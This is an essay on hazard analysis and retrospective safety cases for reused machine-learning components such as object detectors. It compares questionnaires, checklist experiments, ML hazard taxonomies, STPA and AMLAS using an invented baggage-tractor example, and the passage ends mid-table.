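Suppose the tractor maker interviews a perception engineer, a brake engineer and an apron supervisor together. The facilitator starts with the 1993 question on reused software and asks whether anyone foresees problems. The perception engineer mentions that the detector runs a little slowly on the tractor's computer, and nobody adds anything.

The facilitator turns to the cue "functionality" and asks, "Does it throw away any detections on purpose?" "Only boxes that touch the bottom of the picture," the engineer says. "On the car, those were reflections in the bonnet." The facilitator points out that the tractor's camera has no bonnet in view and asks what such a box would be now, and the supervisor answers that it would be somebody standing right up against the bumper.

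The filter was a sensible fix on the car. On the tractor it discards the person closest to the vehicle. The team could write the following hazard record, which is also invented:

- Hazard: the tractor moves off towards a person standing directly in front of it.
- Cause: a filter written for the road car discards boxes that touch the bottom of the image.
- Conditions: the tractor is stationary, and the person is close enough for their feet to be at the bottom of the picture.
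- Controls: none yet. The team could remove the filter or add a bumper sensor.
- Evidence needed: trials with a dummy at measured distances, with the filter on and off.
- Open: whether the detector has other filters that depend on the shape of the car.

NASA's internal audit checklist has an item on whether the hazard analysis included any off-the-shelf, open-source, reused or legacy code. The tractor team could truthfully have ticked "yes" before the interview, because its analysis did include the detector. That would be a fair use of the checklist, which is for auditing whether the analysis took place, but the checklist is a poor substitute for the interview, even with its column for comments.

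The form of the question explains only part of the difference. "Does it throw away any detections on purpose?" is itself a yes-or-no question, but it worked because the facilitator could follow up on the answer, the engineer knew about the filter, and the supervisor knew where people stand. If the detector had arrived as a sealed product, the engineer might have answered "not that I know of". In that case, the facilitator should record an open question for the supplier.

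A long table of causes could help in such a session. NASA's entries on excessive functionality and extra capabilities would both be good cues for finding the reflection filter, if the facilitator didn't show them until people had answered in their own words.

### What the field tests measured

Carr and colleagues tried the questionnaire in 15 field tests at 11 organisations, on active projects that included satellites, military command systems and information systems. One project was at the contract-award stage, one in requirements analysis, one in early testing and two in maintenance. The other ten were between their preliminary and critical design reviews. Most participants were therefore discussing software they were still designing, whereas a team recertifying a reused component has to ask about a finished one, often built by other people.

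According to participants' feedback, the interviews appeared to bring out all the risks that staff had already reported to management, along with others that surprised the managers. All the project managers and most of the participants thought the time was well spent. Staff on projects that had previously used other methods considered those methods slower and less interesting or less effective.

This is reasonable evidence that engineers will tolerate the method and that it brings concerns to managers' attention, but weak evidence that it finds every risk. Participants can check the list only against risks they already know about. The tests had no control group, so an ordinary meeting of the same length might have produced many of the same issues. Carr and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, and they revised it after each test, so the 15 tests did not evaluate one fixed procedure.

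A stronger test would have followed the projects for a few years and compared the problems that occurred with the issues on the list. Such a test would be difficult for hazards, because serious accidents are rare and a hazard may be real even if it never causes one.

The finding about bosses is more convincing. Carr and colleagues report that interviewing people in the same group as their managers always inhibited the subordinates, even in organisations whose staff believed they communicated openly. They did not measure the effect or interview the same people with and without their managers. Still, the interviewers saw it repeatedly, and it fits ordinary experience. Separating people from their bosses also takes almost no effort.

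### Interviews with machine-learning practitioners

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part or step of a system could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Thomas's slides, they model who or what controls the system and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

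The interviews suggested that both methods could usefully structure work that practitioners described as disjointed. They also revealed serious difficulties in fitting such methods into the industry's fast pace. The interviews are good evidence about obstacles, but they can't show how many hazards the practitioners would have found, since they were reacting to the methods and had not yet used them on a project. Social and ethical risk is also a wider subject than physical safety.

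Pace may be the most relevant obstacle for a reused component, because teams often choose an existing model to save time, and long interviews use up some of the time they hoped to save.

### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on incomplete lists. Participants saw a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, and they estimated what share of starting failures each branch accounted for. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems.

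Other participants saw the diagram without three of the named branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have moved its share to "all other problems". The expected figure is therefore the first group's share for "all other problems" plus its shares for the three deleted branches.

| Participants | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the pruned diagram | Expected on the pruned diagram |
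|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruning | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second pruning | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the share for "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points but rose by about 6, so the students recovered about 16 per cent of what was missing. They recovered 28 per cent with the second pruning, and the mechanics recovered 41 per cent. Expertise seems to have helped, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what the experimenters had removed.

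Every participant had "all other problems" printed on the page, but it did little to make them think of the battery, so an "other hazards" row at the end of a questionnaire will probably help just as little. Specific questions about data would address the gap in NASA's table better than a general reminder that unknown causes exist.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. If the same happens with hazard lists, a taxonomy with dozens of entries on code and one on data could make code seem the greater danger simply because its authors divided code more finely.

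The experiment applies only partly to hazard analysis. The participants estimated frequencies for a finished diagram, while hazard analysts try to think of new causes. The participants may also have reasonably assumed that the diagram included the main causes. Engineers could assume the same of an official standard, though, so the effect could still do harm even if this explanation is right. The participants also worked alone, without a facilitator or colleagues from other fields.

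### Whether a longer list changes the decision

Keil, Li and colleagues (2008) tested a checklist more directly in *The Influence of Checklists and Roles on Software Practitioner Risk Perception and Decision-Making*. Software practitioners, some of whom were given a risk checklist, read about a fictional troubled project, identified its risks and decided whether to continue it. Those with the checklist identified more risks, but the checklist had no significant direct effect on their decisions.

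This supports using lists to find risks, within limits. The scenario was on paper, nobody's job depended on the answer, and a count of risks does not show how important each one was. A non-significant result also does not prove that there was no effect. Even so, the experiment separates finding more risks from changing the decision, which safety teams may confuse. A team can fill in a longer hazard log and still approve the same design. For recertification, each serious entry therefore needs a stated consequence, such as a control, a test or a restriction on use, and somebody with the authority to stop the project if that consequence is missing.

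The analysis method matters too. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA and STPA with fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an unwanted event and work back to combinations of causes. Twenty-one bachelor's and master's students applied the techniques to a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

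The students' ratings of how easy the techniques were to understand and use did not differ significantly. STPA led to significantly more of the software safety requirements the experimenters were looking for, but it took longer.

The experiment involved only twenty-one students, and beginners may struggle with different parts of a method than experienced analysts do. It compared the techniques on software safety requirements at the system level, where STPA is meant to be strong, and none of the three systems contained a learned component. The results give a modest reason to prefer STPA when the danger lies in the interaction between parts, such as when a detector works as designed but a tractor relies on it in the wrong conditions. The experiment didn't compare any of the techniques with an interview, so it doesn't show whether STPA would do better than a good questionnaire.

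### Help from language models

A language model can suggest hazards quickly, even when working through a 268-item list. In *Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had a human analyst question ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. They assessed the quality of its answers and concluded that such models may be useful to analysts. They did not compare assisted analysts with unassisted ones, and the model they used is now several generations old. The study shows that the approach was feasible in 2023, but it is a poor guide to how well the approach works today.

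NASA has since used generative AI on a large set of real records (NASA, 2026). It extracted every hazard with a software element from a database shared by several programmes, including the Orion spacecraft, the Space Launch System rocket and the Gateway space station. The top ten hazards included wrong outputs from flight computers, corrupted configuration files, failures of memory isolation and defects common to redundant units running the same software. NASA concluded that many software hazards recur across programmes and recommended coordinated work on them.

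The article gives no figures for how often each type occurred. It also reports no check of the extraction against human readings, so a reader could not tell whether the model missed entries or put them in the wrong group. Some of the similarity could also come from engineers in related programmes, who may copy wording and categories from one another's hazard reports. The list is useful for deciding where to look first, and checking a small sample by hand would show how far to trust it.

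A model that searches old records can find only what somebody recorded. In the invented case, it might retrieve a closed entry in the road-car company's hazard log about people crouching in the dark, which would save the tractor team a lot of reading. It would not find the reflection filter if an engineer remembered it but nobody had written it down.

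## Hazard taxonomies written for learned components

NASA's table of software causes has no entries on training data, and people tend to overlook hazards that a list omits. Since 2020, several groups have published hazard taxonomies for learned components. The entries in these taxonomies are different kinds of thing, so the lists are hard to combine or compare even though they look similar.

Suppose the invented baggage tractor hits a worker crouching beside a cargo hold at night. One cause is that the detector's training images showed few crouching people. The wrong output is that the detector drew no box around the worker. The hazard is that the tractor then rolled towards the worker with its brakes off, and the harm is the worker's broken leg. A taxonomy could have categories for any of these, so a team should check whether the categories describe causes, wrong outputs or harms before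 filing hazards under them.

### Contributions to a system hazard

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the outputs through which a learned component can bring a system into a hazardous state. It divides them into four modes according to whether the team expected such an output, given the requirements and the validation results, and whether the output is accurate, meaning close enough to the true or optimal value.

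| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that is no longer valid, and the car drifts into the next lane |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem further away than it is, and the car steers out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An uncrewed aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
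| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

This scheme is unusual because it includes accurate modes. An ordinary list of failure modes would leave out the lane-marking example, because the component did what its developers trained it to do.

Smith and colleagues separate three limits on an error: the bound within which the output counts as accurate, the larger error that the requirement may allow, and the safety threshold. Suppose the invented detector also estimates how far away a person is. The team counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 0.5 metres, the requirement allows an error of 1 metre, and the tractor normally stops with 0.3 metres to spare. If the detector places a person 0.4 metres too far away, the estimate is accurate, but the tractor still hits them. At 0.8 metres too far, the estimate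 is inaccurate but meets the requirement, and at 1.2 metres it fails the requirement. All three errors are dangerous, but someone who searched only for failed requirements would find only the last. An estimate that is 0.8 metres too near is also inaccurate, but it only makes the tractor stop early.

Smith and colleagues also recommend different controls for different modes. For expected outputs, they mostly recommend prevention, such as adding known hazardous conditions to the training and test data and testing against the safety threshold. For unexpected outputs, they rely more on monitors, fail-safe mechanisms and independent implementations of the same function.

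Whether a behaviour is "expected" depends on what the team knows. If a detector misses people in the dark, that behaviour is unexpected until somebody tests the detector in the dark and expected afterwards, though the worker is in the same danger. Two teams could therefore file the same behaviour under different modes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the expected and unexpected modes differ little in concept and have overlapping causes. They offer the scheme as a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim that it is complete.

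### Root causes over the life cycle

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, lists 24 "AI hazards" from the literature. It uses the term for the underlying reasons a system can't maintain its intended function, such as incorrect labels or overfitting (adapting too closely to the training examples). Safety engineers ordinarily call these causes, so a company that copied the list into its hazard log would still need to identify the hazards themselves.

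Each entry has a position on three axes:

- The life-cycle stage shows when to address the problem: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance.
- The mode shows how to assess it. Engineers can measure a technical problem. A socio-technical one, such as privacy, also needs a judgement about social values. A procedural one, such as a poor design choice, needs a written justification that a second person reviews.
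- The level shows who should act. The developer handles problems in the AI software, while problems in the wider application also need experts in the field where it will be used.

At each stage, the team selects the entries for that stage, drops those irrelevant to the project, and records why. It sets a test and an acceptance criterion for each remaining entry, treats whatever fails, and tests again, because a treatment can make something else worse. If no treatment reduces the risk enough, the developer has to add other safeguards.

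The recorded exclusions would be especially useful to a team that later reused the component. Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the whole process, including this step, on a neural network that detects a type of ground fault in power grids. Such faults can start wildfires and are hard to identify, even for specialists. The network classifies voltage and current measurements and alerts a person, who decides what to do. The team ruled out discriminatory data bias because the data contained only electrical measurements. That reason is sound, but it would need rechecking if somebody added customer data.

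The team kept "lack of robustness" because real measurements are noisy. It planned to simulate a noisier dataset, set a maximum acceptable drop in performance, retrain if necessary, and check that retraining had not reduced overall accuracy. For transparency, it proposed a dashboard that shows the operator the data behind each alert.

The entry on data drift is directly relevant to reuse. Grids differ in size, and local temperature and humidity affect the measurements, so good performance on one grid does not guarantee it on another. The team proposed retraining with data from each new location and regularly comparing incoming data with the training data.

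Schnitzer and colleagues conclude too strongly that the case showed the framework's effectiveness. They simulated the process by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours, and they describe four of the 24 entries. They report no measurements before and after any treatment. The case shows that knowledgeable people can answer the framework's questions in a reasonable time, but the network may be no safer as a result.

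### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), specialists combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "early" with the attributes of each system element to imagine departures from the intended design. The method comes from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to learned components and applies it to an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock.

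They analyse the robot at three levels. These are typical entries:

| Level | Element and guide word | Consequence | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Camera data: "no" | Erratic trajectory | No data from the sensor | Acoustic guidance |
| Development life cycle | Labelling: "wrong" | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a labelling mistake | Check of the labels |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction: "wrong" | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable training setting | Tools that help locate the problem in the network |

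Qi and colleagues call the consequences at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a mislabelled image cannot damage a robot until the model controls something. They redefine some of the old guide words, such as "less", which used to mean too little of a chemical and now means too little data. They also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for tampering by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

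"Incapable" is a useful prompt for the invented detector because an annotator may be unable to see the crouching worker in a very dark picture. The picture then enters the training set labelled as an empty apron, and training rewards the detector for finding nobody there. Adding more night images would not solve this and could make it worse.

The analysis inside the model is less useful for reuse. It lists design mistakes such as too few layers and unsuitable filter sizes, both of which lead to "wrong outputs", as almost any design mistake could. A team that bought the model may be unable to change these details or even find them out. Qi and colleagues let analysts skip this level if they have already found and mitigated all the hazards at the other two.

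The connections between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues link entries that share a guide word, so "no localisation" might explain "no action" by the robot. They admit that experts choose guide words subjectively and that the linking works only when the experts choose identical words. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, but the probabilities are only illustrative. The analysis therefore produces useful tables but no dependable way to trace how a mislabelled image could send a robot off course.

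### Pipeline steps and finished components

Manufacturers have long applied FMEA to production processes as well as products. In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply it to the process of making a model, which they divide into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. All but one of them work at Torc Robotics, an autonomous-vehicle developer, and the method is the company's own.

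They list possible failures and good practices for each step. If a request for data goes out late, the images may come from the wrong season. If the validation data come from the training data, the model may look more reliable than it is. If the deployed software can't be rolled back to an earlier version, a bad update is hard to undo.

The team then rates every failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings:

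risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Multiplying the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection is standard FMEA practice, but a well-known weakness is that serious and minor failures can get the same score. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a potentially fatal failure rated 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, and so does a minor one rated 3, 4 and 5. A team should therefore look at severity separately.

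Some of the listed practices also do not fit the problems they are meant to address. For inadequate feature engineering, a poor choice of the quantities the model learns from, the practice is to document all changes to the data. These records would help someone trace the mistake later but would not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues have not yet published an applied example, so the method's benefits are plausible but undemonstrated. In reuse, it may work best as a questionnaire for the supplier, because a team with only the finished model can't answer most of the questions about how it was made.

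The machine-learning handbook for European space projects (ECSS, November 2024) takes the opposite approach, assuming that training raises no safety issues and treating the model as the smallest unit of software. The failure modes it lists therefore concern the finished component. A function may be absent, wrong or badly timed. An input or output may be too large or too small in amount, incorrect, out of range or of the wrong data type. Engineers work out how each failure affects the component's surroundings and the whole system.

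An engineer can use the list of failure modes without knowing how the model works, which is an advantage when the detector arrives as a sealed product. But ECSS's example is hard to reconcile with its assumption about training. In the example, a model estimates a lunar lander's distance from the surface, and the lander fires its boosters too late and crashes. One possible cause that ECSS suggests is too few training examples for a range of input values. The list would help an engineer identify the late firing but not the gap in the data.

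The public draft of ECSS's *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023) states that the analysis covers operation and not training. It also acknowledges that engineers can never be sure they have found every failure, and advises them to assume that a software failure will occur unless they can prove a lower probability. Carter, Chan and colleagues focus instead on the data, and propose a "data hazard analysis" of the training set in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023).

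For the lander, ECSS suggests a safety cage, a set of rules and monitors that intervenes before a bad output can do serious damage. A conventional algorithm could estimate the distance in parallel, and a monitor could check whether the incoming data resemble the training data. ECSS advises against using one learned model to compensate for another, because both may fail for the same reason. Salay and colleagues are more permissive, proposing redundant recognisers with different training sets. The invented tractor's bumper scanner would be consistent with both approaches if it used fixed rules.

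### Faults from real projects

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues built their *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020) from mistakes developers had already made. They examined 1,059 items from code repositories and a programmers' question-and-answer site, then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who described faults missing from the written sources. They also surveyed 21 other developers, at least half of whom had experienced each of 13 of the 15 fault categories.

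The survey is good evidence that the categories occur in practice, but it can't show that the list is complete. The sources also favour mistakes that developers notice. Developers are likely to ask online about a crash during training, but they may not ask about a detector that trains smoothly and misses crouching workers.

### How mixed levels cause double entries and gaps

The table shows where the invented missed worker would most naturally go in each taxonomy.

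| Taxonomy | Natural entry for the missed worker | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Unexpected with error | Wrong output that contributes to a hazard |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Insufficient data representation | Cause |
| Qi and colleagues | Data collection: "less" | Cause |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Incomplete or insufficient data collected | Cause |
| ECSS | Function performed wrongly | Wrong output |
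| Humbatova and colleagues | Poor training data | Cause |

These entries rightly leave out harms, because harm depends on the setting. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a missed speed-limit sign, which is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. Similarly, missing a person causes no harm if the tractor is parked. A team that reuses a component can often keep the old list of wrong outputs, but it has to assess the harms again.

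Mixing levels in one list causes problems. In Schnitzer and colleagues' list, the missed worker could also go under "inadequate specification" of the operating conditions, "unreliability in corner cases", "operational data issues" or "data drift". A poor specification is a cause, unreliability in rare cases is the resulting behaviour, and "operational data issues" describes the stage at which somebody notices the problem. A careful team could therefore make five entries for one danger. If it then added night images and closed the entry on data representation, nobody would know whether the other four still needed to be open.

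Schmitt and colleagues have a similar problem. They list incomplete or outdated data in almost the same words under data requesting, collection and ingestion. They describe poor handling of missing values as a failure in their text, but as a cause of another failure, "insufficient data preprocessing", in their template. Qi and colleagues list localisation, which the robot performs at sea, among the development steps, so broken sensors appear alongside labelling mistakes.

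Mixing levels also hides gaps, because a long list can look complete while one level is nearly empty. One example is the invented reflection filter, which discards boxes at the bottom of the picture. The closest entry in Schmitt and colleagues' list is a general one on integration failures at deployment. The filter does not belong among the training causes, because nobody trained it, and it is not a malfunction, because it does what its programmer intended. An engineer would probably find it only by starting from the hazard and asking what could stop the tractor from braking when somebody is standing in front of it.

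The remedy is to write one record for each hazard, even if it has several possible causes, with separate fields for the harm, the wrong output and the possible causes. Category names from any of the taxonomies can then serve as labels in those fields.

### A complete hazard record

This record for the missed worker is invented throughout.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tractor moves towards a person in its path with its brakes off |
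| Possible harm | Crushing injury or death |
| Wrong output | No box around a crouching worker by the time the tractor is 4 metres away |
| Conditions | Night, apron lights on, worker in the shadow of an aircraft, speed up to 10 km/h, full load of carts |
| Possible causes | Few crouching people in the training images; few night images; annotators overlooked people in dark images; camera lower than on the car. None confirmed |
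| Model version | Detector 3.2 as supplied, without fine-tuning |
| Data version | Road-car training set, March 2025. The tractor team has a summary but not the images |
| Inherited assumptions | People stand or walk: false here. The camera is at windscreen height: false here. About 5 per cent of encounters happen at night: false here, about 60 per cent. Headlights light people from the front: not checked |
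| Earlier record | The road-car company closed "person crouching in the vehicle's path in the dark" as not credible |
| Existing control | Speed limit of 10 km/h |
| Proposed control | Bumper laser scanner that can stop the tractor without the detector |
| Evidence held | Daytime street tests of the detector; brake tests with a full load |
| Evidence missing | Night trials with crouching dummies and the camera at tractor height; number of crouching people in the training images; check of labels in dark images; trials of the scanner |
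| Decision | No night operation until the missing evidence is available and acceptable |
| Owner | Lead perception engineer, by name. Only the safety manager can lift the restriction |
| Reopen if | The model, training data, camera position or apron lighting changes |

The figure of 4 metres is the tractor's stopping distance. At 10 km/h it travels about 2.8 metres per second. If it takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, the distance is

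speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 2.8 × 0.5 + 2.8² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 4.0 metres.

If rain halves the deceleration, the distance rises to about 6.6 metres. The recorded distance applies only to a dry surface, but the record doesn't list that condition. A good reviewer would send it back and ask for either "dry" to be added to the conditions or a longer distance.

The inherited assumptions are the most useful part of the record for recertification. The road-car company may have had good reasons for each one, including those marked "false here". If the record listed only the wrong output, a later reader might conclude that the detector was defective and replace it with another road-car model that relied on the same assumptions.

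The exact versions show which model each trial covers. After any fine-tuning, somebody has to reopen the record and repeat the trials.

The causes remain "possible" because nobody has separated their effects. The team could start by photographing a crouching dummy with the tractor's camera in good light. If the detector reliably finds the dummy, posture and camera height are probably not the main problem, and the team can concentrate on darkness. ECSS also suggests logging the model's inputs and outputs whenever a safety cage detects an invalid output. On the tractor, images logged when the scanner detected a person but the detector did not would show which causes matter most.

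### The case for taxonomies

Taxonomies help engineers find hazards they might otherwise miss. An engineer considering night driving will probably think of dark images but may forget the people who labelled them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81 per cent of their own earlier labels. An entry on incorrect labels is therefore useful even when the annotators are careful. A taxonomy cannot guarantee that an analysis is complete, but it lets a team see which categories it has considered.

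Category labels provide limited traceability. They can connect a hazard to a training set and a test, so that an assessor can find the evidence, but they do not show that the training set produced the behaviour. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical methods for tracing a safety requirement to what a model has learned, and repeated retraining makes the task harder. They consider satisfaction arguments promising. These are written explanations of why particular data, design choices and results are enough to meet a requirement. The invented tractor team would have to explain why its night images adequately represent the apron, and a reviewer could disagree with the explanation.

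Shared categories should also make it possible to compare hazard logs, for instance those of the road car and the tractor. If the car's log has twenty entries on weather and none on posture, the tractor team knows to look for posture hazards. This works only if both teams categorize hazards in the same way. None of the groups that published these taxonomies reports testing whether separate teams would choose the same category for the same hazard. Given the labelling experiment and the overlaps in the lists, they often might not.

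### The objection from system theory

Engineers who take a system-theoretic view argue that hazard analysis should not start with individual components, because accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all meet their specifications. STPA therefore starts with how the whole system is controlled.

The invented tractor illustrates the objection. Suppose its detector meets a requirement to find a person in at least 80 per cent of camera frames. The brake controller waits for five detections in a row before it brakes, so that a single false detection can't stop the tractor. If the detector misses the person in every fifth frame, the controller never receives five detections in a row, and the tractor never brakes. An engineer who checked the detector and the controller separately against their requirements could pass both.

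Smith and colleagues' modes cover this case, since they include outputs that meet the requirement but cross the safety threshold. To identify the case, though, somebody has to derive that threshold from how the controller uses the boxes. Smith and colleagues recognise that a component's contribution often depends on other components, but they leave the analysis of those interactions out of scope.

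Defenders of taxonomies can reply that they were never meant to replace system analysis. Smith and colleagues describe component-level methods as support for analysis at higher levels, and Schmitt and colleagues present theirs as one part of a wider safety case. A control analysis can establish that a missing brake command is dangerous, but engineers still need to know why a detector might miss a person. General control theory does not lead them to check how annotators labelled dark images. Qi and colleagues add that HAZOP is easier to carry out and explain than STPA.

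The reply is convincing that both kinds of analysis are needed, but the objection is right that the taxonomies should come second. The small student experiment that favoured STPA for finding software safety requirements modestly supports this order. On the invented tractor, the team would start with a brake command that is missing, late or too short, then find the rule requiring five consecutive boxes, and then use the taxonomies to investigate the missed frames. A team that started with the taxonomies might spend months collecting images to improve the detector, when a rule of four boxes out of five would have made the tractor brake in this case without changing the model.

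## How a safety case is built for a component that already exists

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they need evidence that they have dealt with each one. For a reused component, the best time to collect much of that evidence was years ago, when other people were building the component for another system. A retrospective safety case is one that a team writes after the component exists, using evidence that has survived or that they can still produce.

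Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, assumes that safety work starts while the component is still being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes 17 activities in six stages, which safety engineers carry out in parallel with the developers' work. When a test reveals a weakness, they can go back and change the data, the model or even the requirements. At the end of each stage, they fill in an argument pattern, a standard outline with blanks for the project's details. The completed outlines together make up the component's safety case.

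A team that inherits a finished model can't follow this process, but it can use the six stages as a checklist of what a complete case contains.

### What survives from each AMLAS stage

In stage 1, scoping, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. In the AMLAS example, a car's detector must identify the pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. Stage 2 turns this into a requirement on the model's output. For example, the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Stage 3 covers the data, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats as an encoding of the component's specification. The developers train and test the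 model in stage 4. In stage 5, engineers verify it on inputs that were not in the training data, and in stage 6 they integrate it into the system and check that it still meets the system's safety requirements.

| AMLAS stage | What the new team may recover | What it can produce now | What may be gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Old operating conditions and hazard log | A new scope for the new system | Unwritten reasons for closing old hazards |
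| 2. Safety requirements | Old accuracy targets | Requirements derived from the new hazards | How the developers weighed one target against another |
| 3. Data | Images, labels and labelling instructions, if the supplier shares them | Data from the new setting; a fresh check of some old labels | Why the developers chose or dropped particular data |
| 4. Model learning | Model file, training code and settings | Tests of the finished model | Discarded models and the reasons for rejecting them |
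| 5. Verification | Old test reports | New verification data and tests | The independence of the old test set |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests from the old system | Integration tests on the new system | Little that the new system needs |

Stages 1, 2 and 6 are least affected, because they depend on the surrounding system and the team has to repeat them anyway. Hawkins and colleagues define the component as the model together with the computer it runs on, so moving the model to a baggage tractor's computer changes the component even if the model file is identical. An AMLAS case also includes an explicit assumption that the system's engineers set the right requirements for the component. In the invented road-car company's case, that assumption would be about a car, so the tractor team would have a premise about the wrong vehicle if it copied the argument.

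The losses in the middle stages are worse. Suppose the road-car company left out all its car-park images because the labels were poor. The tractor team could fill the gap by photographing people among parked vehicles, but only if it knew about the gap. Searching the remaining images might reveal it, but not whether the developers had investigated it and found it harmless.

Lost records of discarded models can also make an old test result misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company trained 20 candidate detectors, each of which really misses 5 per cent of people, and tested each of them on 400 people. By chance, the measured miss rates would vary with a standard deviation of

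√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

The lowest of 20 such results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate. If the company chose the detector with the lowest result, its report would show a miss rate of about 3 per cent for a detector that misses 5 per cent. The bias would be smaller if all the candidates were tested on the same 400 people, because their errors would overlap. But someone who has only the chosen detector's report can't tell how many candidates there were, and so can't correct for the choice. New test images that nobody has used to train or choose a model would give an unbiased estimate, but the old images can't be made independent again.

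A team with a sealed model also cannot retrain it. In ordinary AMLAS work, developers may respond to a failed verification test by gathering more data and training again, but the new owner of a sealed model can only restrict its use, add protection around it or reject it.

### The older approach to SOUP

Engineers had a similar problem with ordinary software long before AMLAS. In 2001, two research reports for the UK Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator, set out an approach to justifying software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP). The team first works out how much the whole system's safety depends on the existing software, then changes the design to reduce that dependence, for instance by adding a wrapper or an independent protection system. It then collects evidence about the software in proportion to the remaining risk and presents it in a safety case. The evidence comes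 from the supplier's records, code analysis, tests and experience in service.

The order of work, wrappers and independent protection carry over well to learned components, but most methods of gathering evidence about the software itself do not.

Code analysis is the method that most clearly loses value when the component is a neural network. An engineer who reads the network's code can confirm that it does its arithmetic correctly, but not that it detects people in the dark. In ordinary software, analysts can sometimes show that only a few modules matter for safety and that the rest can't interfere with them. A network has no separate module for detecting crouching people, because all its detections share most of their weights.

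Testing is also less efficient. When ordinary code treats every input between two limits the same way, a tester can try a few values and the limits themselves. A network may give different answers to two pictures that look alike to a person, so testing a few inputs reveals less about the others. Defects are also harder to document than ordinary software bugs, which a supplier can list with their triggers and fixes. A defect such as "misses some people at night" has no exact trigger, and retraining to fix it may change the model's behaviour by day. Experience in service also has statistical problems, discussed later.

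### Working backwards from the new use

For a learned component, a sensible order combines the system-first approach to SOUP with the AMLAS checklist:

1. Fix the new use and its hazards.
2. Derive requirements on the component.
3. List the inherited evidence, with the assumptions behind each item.
4. Mark each item valid, invalid or unknown for the new use.
5. Fill the gaps with tests, or avoid them with restrictions and monitors.
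6. State what remains.

A team that starts at step 3 because the old evidence is already there will tend to write claims to fit that evidence.

In the earlier example of the invented tractor, the hazard is rolling towards a person with its brakes off. The new use is towing carts at up to 10 km/h on a lit apron, by day and night, in dry and wet weather. On a wet surface, the tractor needs about 6.6 metres to stop. If the brake controller still waits for five boxes in a row and the camera takes ten pictures per second, the wait lasts half a second, during which the tractor travels another 1.4 metres. The run of five boxes therefore has to start while the person is still at least 8 metres away.

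The team also needs to decide how often the detector may fail to do this. Suppose the safety analysis tolerates one failure to stop in 100,000 encounters, and the bumper scanner misses one person in 1,000. If the scanner and the detector fail independently, the detector may fail in one encounter in 100:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to set less demanding safety requirements for a learned component when non-learned parts provide redundancy. The team still needs evidence that these parts fail independently of the learned component. For example, dark clothing reflects less light to a camera and can also reflect less of a laser scanner's beam, so both could have trouble detecting the same person.

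The claim for the hypothetical detector is that, in at least 99 out of 100 encounters, it produces five consecutive boxes around a person, starting when the person is at least 8 metres away. This applies with the camera at tractor height on the lit apron. The team can then sort the material it inherited against this claim.

| Inherited item (invented) | Assumption behind it | Status for this claim |
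|---|---|---|
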